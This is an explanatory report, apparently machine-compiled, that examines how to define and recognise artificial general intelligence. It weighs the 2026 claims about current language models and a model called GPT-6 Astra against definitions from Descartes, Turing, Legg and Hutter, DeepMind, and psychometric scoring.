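# Can philosophers recognise artificial general intelligence, and what would their acceptance establish?

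## The question and its background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with broad cognitive ability at about the human level, though its exact definition is disputed. For decades the dispute had little practical importance, because no system came close to qualifying under most definitions. That changed with large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to hold a conversation, write software and work through mathematics. Some experts now say publicly that AGI already exists. They include philosophers, whose discipline debated the nature of mind long before computers existed.

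### The claims of 2026

Philosophers were drawn into the argument in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, current LLMs are generally intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks combines philosophy with data science and policy. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, places all four at UC San Diego, but *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists Danks at the University of Virginia.

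Johnson quotes Chen as saying that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too. The four base this conclusion on accumulated behavioural evidence, not a single decisive test, and they concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

They published a Comment that *Nature* had invited. It surveys existing evidence and answers objections over five pages, and the PubMed database files it under "News". The philosopher Martin Peterson, who found it fairly convincing, reminded other readers of Daily Nous that it is not a peer-reviewed paper. So appearing in *Nature* adds less to its credibility than it might seem to. The Comment deserves whatever weight its arguments and the considered opinion of four informed people merit.

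Seven months later, people in industry made the same claim. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, and added "I think we're there" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, then posted "AGI has arrived" on X, on 6 September according to Caporal (*Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*). Huang credited both Astra and the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained it (Free Press Journal, *AGI Has Arrived*).

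*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, which has a journal and a conference on the subject, found that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) quotes this definition alongside Brockman's words. Brockman doesn't seem to have measured Astra against it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalled that the company had once expected a single moment that everyone would agree on. Days before the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", a remark that Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* places next to Brockman's.

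These were personal remarks. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Caporal describes a count of references to "AGI" and "superintelligence" in American securities filings up to 14 October 2026. Of 515 large listed companies, only Meta had used such language in an annual report, in January, well before Astra. As of November 2026, no company appears to have turned a remark like Brockman's into a formal declaration.

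Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who writes widely on AI, made a more careful claim that month in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he defined AGI before judging whether a model had reached it. He took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judged Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Readers who disagree with Mollick can tell whether they dispute his definition or his assessment of the model, which they could not do with Brockman's and Huang's claims.

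### From Descartes to the term AGI

René Descartes, in part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), asked how anyone could distinguish a human being from a machine that looked and moved like one. He offered two tests, one of which concerns language. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, even in response to touch, so that it asks what you want when you touch it in one spot and cries out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not imagine a machine that arranges its words in endlessly varied ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can.

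His other test concerns breadth. A machine might do some things as well as any of us, or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and had no knowledge of what it was doing. Descartes considered reason a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation. He held that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and he thought it impossible in practice to fit enough of these arrangements into one body.

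Descartes's argument already contains the idea that the word "general" would later express. Chen and colleagues similarly use a pocket calculator as an example of something that is superhuman at one task but has no general intelligence. But Descartes's confidence rested on a guess that a mechanism needs a separate device for each thing it does, and LLMs cast doubt on that guess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that one can then ask the system to do an open-ended range of things.

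Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computing, proposed testing machines by conversation alone. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he found the question of whether machines can think too unclear to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. In the first version of the game, a judge puts questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In what became the standard Turing test, the judge simply tries to tell a machine from a human being.

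Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge, after five minutes of questions, would mistake a machine for the human at least 30 per cent of the time. Johnson reports that in March 2025 other researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

Turing was more cautious about the game than people often remember. Brockman, for example, told Stratechery that Turing had proposed to define as intelligent any machine that a human could not tell from another human. But Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the game, so losing proves little. Turing thought this need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, adds that the paper hardly uses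 the word "intelligence" after its title. Its question is about thinking, and it is not obvious that Turing had any notion of *general* intelligence in mind.

That notion got its present name half a century later. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined "AGI" in 2002. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, but Goertzel and Legg brought it into wider use. Goertzel wanted a book title and a label for researchers who were tired of "narrow" AI, meaning programs that perform one task each. Musser describes these researchers as an iconoclastic community that had persisted through the lean 1990s, when, as Goertzel recalls, people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was a nutcase. Goertzel loosely defined AGI as a system with a reasonable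 degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created.

The term's meaning then changed as companies and investors adopted it. Many people now use it to mean a machine that is far above the human level, or one that is conscious, as Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced that AGI had arrived, based on that year's much weaker models. Goertzel has been using Astra and says it still lacks a creative spark.

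### Four properties and three questions

Goertzel's early definition combines several properties, and so does much of the present argument. At least four are involved. Intelligence here means the ability to do cognitive tasks well. It comes in degrees, and it is general when it extends over a wide range of tasks. Understanding is a grasp of what one's words are about and of why an answer is right. A student who has memorised a proof can write it out perfectly without understanding it, which is why examiners change the problem slightly. Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences. There is something it is like to be a conscious creature, in the phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974. Agency is the capacity to have goals and act to pursue them.

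Some of these properties can clearly exist without general intelligence. A mouse very probably feels pain and certainly pursues goals, but nobody credits it with general intelligence at the human level. It is much harder to say whether general intelligence can exist without the other properties. Chen and colleagues hold that it doesn't require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers when consulted and otherwise does nothing. Will Conner, who disclaims expertise on the topic, replied on Daily Nous that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively, and that their Comment offers too little argument against this.

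Whether or not Conner is right, he states the link between agency and intelligence openly, so others can dispute it. Confusion arises when such a link is left unstated. For example, a philosopher who says that no LLM is conscious needs a further premise, that general intelligence requires consciousness, to conclude that no LLM is an AGI. Many people who agree that no LLM is conscious would reject that premise. Someone who hears "AGI has arrived" and concludes that OpenAI has built something that can suffer is also relying on an unstated link between intelligence and consciousness.

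There are also three distinct questions here: whether a given system is an AGI, whether anyone can know that it is, and what it means that an expert says so. A system could be an AGI without anyone being able to find out, and an expert could be right by luck or wrong despite good evidence. Brockman's invitation to readers to decide for themselves blurs the difference between a system being an AGI and a reader judging that it is. If "AGI" has a definite meaning, a reader's decision can be mistaken, and if it has none, it's unclear what the reader would be deciding.

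In this report, "acceptance" means an expert's public, considered statement that a given system is an AGI. The *Nature* Comment is a clear example. Brockman's sign-off at a product launch is a doubtful one, because he knows the technology well but was also selling it.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

A simple rule from probability theory helps with the question of what anyone can know, and it applies to test results and expert statements alike. It works with odds. If a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, it is four times as likely to be false as true, so the odds in its favour are 1 to 4. When new evidence comes in, the odds change like this:

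new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose you wake up and wonder whether it rained in the night. The forecast gave a 20 per cent chance, so the odds of rain start at 1 to 4. Then you see the street is wet. The street would be wet 90 per cent of the time after rain, and about 10 per cent of the time without it, because a neighbour sometimes washes a car. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. Multiplying the starting odds by 9 gives new odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69 per cent.

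Now suppose it is Tuesday, and a cleaning lorry hoses down the street before dawn every Tuesday. The street would be wet whether or not it had rained, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The wet street isn't evidence of rain, even though it looks the same as it would on any other morning.

The strength of an expert's acceptance as evidence depends on how much more likely the expert would be to say "this is an AGI" if it were one than if it were not. Huang sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. If he would probably have written his post about any sufficiently impressive model, the post should do little to change a reader's mind, even if what he wrote is true. The four academics had no product to launch, which makes their acceptance better evidence, though academics have their own reasons to like a bold thesis. It is harder to tell how far their judgement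 depends on the facts.

Applying the rule also requires a criterion, a stated condition by which a system counts or does not count as generally intelligent, and no amount of evidence can substitute for one. A likelihood ratio depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and nobody can work that out for "AGI has arrived" until someone has said what would make it true.

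## Choosing what "general intelligence" is to mean

Anyone judging whether Astra is an AGI can choose from many criteria, and the choice can decide the verdict before anyone looks at a result. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, computer scientists, cognitive scientists and people who work in policy or ethics often mean different things by the term. Some definitions are based on tasks, others on paid work or test scores, and they compare machines with different groups of people.

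### Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It is close to how many people use the term, it doesn't depend on consciousness or on what the system is made of, and "almost" allows for odd failures. But it is vague in ways that matter. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that phrases of this kind leave at least three parameters unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The last is easy to overlook, but a person with a week and a library can do tasks that the same person can't do from memory in an hour.

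"A human" could mean an average adult. It could also mean an expert in each field, so that the system has to match radiologists at reading scans and tax lawyers at tax law. Or it could mean an imaginary person who has all of those skills and can combine them. A system might match each expert on an exam in that expert's field and still fail at a project that draws on several fields, which the imaginary person could complete.

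These standards are further apart than they sound. If ten abilities varied independently among people, about one person in a thousand would be at or above the median in all ten (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Only one in ten billion would be in the top tenth for all ten, which probably means nobody alive. The true shares must be larger, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Even so, it's hard to imagine one person being among the best radiologists, tax lawyers, translators and physicists.

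Chen and colleagues assume that ordinary people have general intelligence. Ordinary people would fail the composite test, so their definition is consistent only if it compares a machine with one individual. A reader who thinks of AGI as a machine that could replace any professional is using the composite, and will find their claim absurd mainly because of this difference in definition rather than the evidence.

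Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that specifying which humans are meant would make "human-level" an adequate standard. People differ by education, culture and access to tools. Even a fixed human baseline would describe competence suited to a narrow range of tasks, since people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and not a definition. That conclusion seems hasty, because a sociological comparison can be usable when it names the group and the task, as "plays chess better than the median club player" does.

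### Does motor skill count?

The word "cognitive" needs the same care. Some critics object that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that this objection reflects an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicates by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this answer puzzling because Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by what humans can do. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might be intelligent but would lack motor control, so it would not have AGI under their definition.

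They can respond to this difficulty in two ways. The first relies on the word "almost", since a system could fail at the motor tasks and still do almost everything else. Whether it does depends on how one counts tasks, and there is no agreed way to count them. Tying a shoelace, pouring tea and threading a needle could be three tasks or one.

The other option is to say that motor skill isn't cognitive, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skill and touch in order to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But this reason doesn't justify leaving out all motor skill. If a model has remote control of an excellent robot hand and still can't tie a shoelace, it lacks the necessary control, which in people comes largely from the brain.

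Hawking's case doesn't help much either. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted autonomously, with technological assistance, for most of his adult life. Conner also noticed a switch between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". People might well grant that the alien has intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need them to grant that it has general intelligence.

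The history of the term also supports Story's position. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that the meaning of AGI at first included physical activities, and that most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics lagged behind computing. The demand for motor skill therefore predates LLMs, so critics did not invent it to exclude them.

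Story is therefore right to object to the word "bias", because if someone defines AGI by what humans can do, others may fairly ask about everything humans do. But Chen and colleagues could still claim AGI in a narrower sense if they restricted their definition to tasks that people can do at a computer, as Mollick does, and presented that restriction as a choice.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work rather than cognition, requiring that it outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An employer or a statistics office could in principle check whether a system meets this definition without any theory of the mind. The definition is also relevant to whether people will keep their jobs, which is what many want to know about AGI.

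The charter's definition fits general intelligence badly. No single person outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so every person fails it. The wording isn't limited to cognitive work, so nursing, cooking and building all count. The value of work also depends on prices. If machines translate so well that the price of translation collapses, translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and the machines' skill at it counts for less. On a strict reading, unpaid work such as looking after one's own child doesn't count at all.

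Hendrycks and colleagues use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, and reserve "AGI" for human-level cognition. They mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without any general intelligence.

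OpenAI has also used other measures. Fortune (2024) described five internal levels that the company had shown its employees, in ascending order: conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. None was labelled AGI, so employees couldn't have used the levels to tell when the company had met its charter's definition.

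### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that doesn't mention humans at all. Kenny Easwaran, on Daily Nous, called it the best case he knows of for "universal intelligence". The idea is to add up how well an agent does in every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

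Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far. An environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. The sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

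A toy version with three environments shows how it works. The program lengths are invented and much shorter than real ones. The specialist always presses the left button, and the generalist does moderately well in all three environments.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two presses of the right button pay | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
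| A small maze with a prize | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 1/4 × 1, which is 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), which is about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher because the one environment it can handle is the simplest, and so has the most weight. The full formula covers infinitely many environments, which gives a generalist many more chances to earn reward, but the simplest ones still have a large share of the weight.

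Now suppose that in a different programming language the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 2. The specialist's score drops to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.244, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids any bias towards humans, but someone still has to choose the language, and that choice can affect which agent counts as more intelligent.

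Nobody can calculate an exact score with the formula either, because no program can compute K for every environment. And since nobody knows what a human would score, the formula doesn't set a threshold for general intelligence. It gives an exact meaning to "more intelligent than", which is valuable for theory, but a judge who has to answer yes or no about Astra can't use it directly.

### DeepMind's levels

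In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by breadth and performance. A system's breadth is either narrow or general, where "general" means it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. For performance, "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least the median of skilled adults, and "Expert" means at least their 90th percentile. There are two levels above Expert, the higher of which requires outperforming everyone.

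The grid lets people agree that a system is broad while disagreeing about how good it is. It also specifies the comparison group. But it doesn't list the tasks, and a percentile among skilled adults means little until someone has chosen the tasks and tested the adults.

Readers of DeepMind's scale have also disagreed about where it places current models. Aguilera Briones reports that it rates frontier language models as "Emerging AGI" and reserves "Competent AGI", the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI, for systems that nobody has yet released. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an essay on how AI researchers and psychologists use the term "general intelligence", describes the models as "Competent" narrow AI, outside every level of AGI. The first account is the better one, because Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". A person can therefore truthfully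 say that AGI has existed since 2023 on DeepMind's scale, even though the models of that year fell short of the level that most people mean by "AGI".

### The ten-ability score

Psychologists have studied general intelligence for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that the debate about AI has largely ignored their tests. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They define AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on which test results rise and fall together. They adapted human tests for ten broad abilities and made each ability worth ten points.

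| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This scheme is valuable because anyone can see where a model falls short. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and there seems to be no official score for a later one. The scheme is a set of task descriptions, not an automatic test, so other people can grade newer models themselves.

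The definition still contains debatable choices, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The examples are in English and are not culturally neutral. Equal weighting, which makes speed count as much as mathematics, is one possibility among many. A score of 100 per cent represents mastery across all the tested abilities, which is more than a college degree implies, so the "well-educated adult" starts to resemble the composite again. They recommend publishing the whole profile because the total can mislead. A system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage, they write, would have a form of amnesia.

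Fourati turns this last worry into a rival score. In an ordinary average, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, drops much more when any score is low. Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58 per cent on the ordinary average (apparently from an earlier version of the scores), 16 per cent on the geometric mean and 24 per cent on his own measure, which averages over a range of stricter and more lenient means.

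The 16 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor. A floor of one millionth of full marks reproduces his figure, while one thousandth would give about 31 per cent and one billionth about 8 per cent. Nobody has measured which of these floors matches GPT-5's true ability to store memories. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent fits better with GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales can be close by accident.

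His underlying point is good, though. We can't determine from the ten test results whether an excellent mathematician who can't form new memories is halfway to general intelligence or nowhere near it.

### Paradigm cases

Chen and colleagues hold that people recognise clear examples of a concept without needing its exact boundary, as most of us do with "bald" or "river". Human beings are the clear example of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. A judge then considers which of the two a new system resembles more, rather than relying on a score.

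They also rule out four supposed requirements: perfection, universality, similarity to humans and superintelligence. Three of these cannot be necessary if humans are the clear example of general intelligence, because every person makes mistakes, nobody can do every cognitive task, and nobody far outperforms the rest of humanity in every area.

Rejecting similarity to humans as a requirement takes a separate argument, such as the one about the alien, because humans obviously meet it. Critics dispute this rejection most. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued on Daily Nous that we first understand intelligence from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have good reason to think that they are doing something "appropriately similar to what we do". For Maudlin, this includes how they do it as well as what they produce. He thinks a definition by output alone fails immediately,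 because a machine could in principle store ready-made answers.

So Maudlin starts from the same clear example as Chen and colleagues but reaches the opposite criterion. The paradigm-case approach works well when a new case resembles an old one in every respect people care about. But an LLM resembles a person in conversation and a calculator in its origins, and the approach has no rule for which resemblance counts. It also leaves unclear what result would show that a model is *not* an AGI, which makes a claim that a model is one easier to accept than to refute.

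### One model, several verdicts

The AGI Society's comparison of 10 September 2026 lets readers apply different definitions of general intelligence to the same evidence. It sets Astra's published results beside tests that researchers have proposed, though the Society acknowledges that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On two benchmarks for AI agents, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, it scored 41.4 and 59.3 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent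 of levels.

The AGI Society separates evidence about Astra from evidence about other systems. OpenAI attributed its proposed solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in mathematics, to a more capable internal model. Astra only formalised and verified the result, so the discovery is not evidence about Astra. The society's table lists only "prior GPT evidence" for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a system passes by originating something its designers can't explain. Astra itself counts as untested on both.

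Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* adds one more definition. The consultancy published its criteria in August 2025 and judges that Astra now meets them. The other verdicts below seem to follow from applying each definition to the same results.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all cognitive tasks at a computer, compared with an average adult | Probably yes | Learning over months; many everyday tasks |
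| The same, compared with an expert in each field | Doubtful | Most professions |
| OpenAI's charter | Open | The share of paid work that it does better than people; physical work |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | None possible | The whole score, for Astra and for humans |
| DeepMind's levels | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" open | Rank among skilled adults on most tasks |
| Ten-ability score | Open | All ten parts, officially |
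| Paradigm cases, as Chen and colleagues use them | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes, barely | Collaboration over months |

The first two rows differ only in what "a human" means. Astra's mathematics is far beyond the average adult's. Its percentage scores on the agent benchmarks leave plenty of room for experts to do better, but without matched human scores we can't tell whether they would.

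Forrester's "yes" depends heavily on its definition. Its first stage covers software that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would count as narrow under most of the other definitions. Even so, Forrester finds that Astra only just meets the learning criterion, because what it learns disappears at the end of a run, and calls its collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester deserves some credit for writing the criteria a year before the model existed.

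People could still dispute the ten-ability row after someone fills it in, because the overall score depends on how the abilities are averaged. If a grader gave Astra full marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage, the ordinary average would be 90 per cent. The geometric mean would be zero, or about 25 per cent with the floor that reproduces Fourati's figure for GPT-5.

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025. He used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. The claim could not be assessed under the economic definitions without data on how much labour the systems had replaced, and the other three families did not support it. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone,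 so another scorer might disagree about individual results, but the table for Astra shows the same spread.

### Is there a neutral definition?

Better science may not settle which definition of general intelligence is right. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason for this doubt in 1956, when he described some concepts, including art and democracy, as "essentially contested". People can know all the same facts about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is truly democratic, because calling it democratic is partly a form of praise and they weigh the concept's several components differently.

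Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's account to AGI. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise, has many parts and changes as new cases appear. He cites the 2023 dispute over Microsoft researchers' claim to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that amounted to general intelligence. He doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, and he leaves open whether the rival parties share an exemplar, as Gallie requires. Humans are an obvious candidate, although a few people deny that they have general intelligence.

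The prediction that evidence alone won't settle the matter seems right for systems with uneven abilities, such as Astra, but less convincing as a claim about every possible system. A machine that learned continuously, did every paid job better than people and could use a robot to tie shoelaces would satisfy nearly all the definitions above that can be used to classify a system. People might still dispute the word, but the dispute would matter much less.

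A second argument is that defining AGI involves choosing what to value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, classifies definitions of AGI and finds that writers often present these choices as technical. The definitions above contain several, including the choices to give speed as much weight as mathematics, to give touch none, and to value work when somebody pays for it. Ideas of intelligence have also varied across place and time, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to help choose what a definition should value. That would make the definition fairer and more widely acceptable, but it would still reflect the values of those who took part.

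Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He treats AGI as a relation rather than a property of the system alone. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) to mean that agent A is generally intelligent relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π and a budget B of computing power, memory, time and tools. (Legg and Hutter use μ for a single environment.) To qualify, the agent must satisfy nine axioms, which concern breadth, adapting to a new task, transferring experience between tasks, combining skills, withstanding small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, knowing how confident to be and obeying constraints.

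Breadth, for example, means that the agent has at least a 1 − δ chance of performing well enough on a randomly drawn task, where δ is the allowed failure rate. His first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one distribution that puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, and another that puts it all on a task the agent does badly. These distributions are extreme, but the point also applies to realistic ones, since an exam board and a kindergarten would draw very different tasks.

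His second theorem is about how a change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a model. Suppose a definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a model fails on 3 per cent. If the mix changes so that 3 per cent of all draws come from a task the model always fails, its failure rate becomes 0.97 × 3 per cent + 3 per cent, which is 5.9 per cent, and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his proof covers only changes larger than the allowed failure rate. A change of 1 per cent would leave the model at just under 4 per cent and still qualified. A verdict well clear of the threshold can therefore survive small changes, although one near it is fragile.

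Another result rules out an obvious fix, which is to require good average performance under every distribution of tasks. One of these distributions puts all its weight on the agent's worst task, so the requirement amounts to being good at that task. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks would therefore score 0.1 overall. People would also score low, because everyone is very bad at some task.

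Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely. The argument draws on theorems about procedures that have to give the right answer for every possible program. A judge of Astra only has to estimate how one system performs on a stated set of tasks, and sampling can do that with a known margin of error.

### Judging without a neutral definition

If these critics are right, "Astra is an AGI" is incomplete in the same way as "Maria is tall". Maria may be tall for a twelve-year-old and short for a basketball player, so "Maria is tall" is true or false only once someone names the comparison. Majumdar calls unqualified claims of AGI undefined rather than false. A judge can ask whoever makes the claim to name the tasks, the comparison group, the allowed failures and the tools, and can then assess the completed claim.

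The judge's purpose can narrow the choice of definition. A labour ministry has good reason to use something like the economic definition, whatever its faults as an account of the mind. A philosopher who wants to know whether machines can share a kind of intelligence with us has little use for that definition and will care more about Maudlin's dispute with Chen and colleagues over similarity.

It also helps to fix the definition before the results come in and to record, as Aguilera Briones recommends, who wrote it, who benefits from its verdict and who may revise it. An author who benefits isn't necessarily wrong, but a company that picks its definition after seeing its model's scores can nearly always find one that the model meets.

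Finally, a judge can test a system against several reasonable definitions and see whether the answer changes. A pocket calculator fails every definition in the table that gives a verdict, so nobody needs to settle the meaning of AGI to know that a calculator isn't AGI. The answer for Astra does change, so anyone who gives a plain yes or no has also chosen a definition, and should be able to defend that choice separately. Information Age quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh as saying that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test", so even a judge who has settled on a definition will have to combine many imperfect results.

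## Inferring intelligence from what a system does

Before combining results, a judge has to make sure that they all come from the same system, which can be hard to tell from a name like "Astra". The name can mean the model itself, a huge set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into a reply. It can also mean the model together with its harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a test. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, an essay on LLMs and the Turing test, Rapaport (2026) calls the difference between a model and the system around it important but says he will usually ignore it, as most public arguments about AGI do.

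### One model with two scores

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The test is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. Because this leaves out people who failed the level, the baseline is probably a little stricter than a typical person's performance.

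With the standard harness, a model keeps only those thoughts from earlier turns that it chose to write down in its notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's maker designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. Astra's scores differed enormously between the two:

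| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

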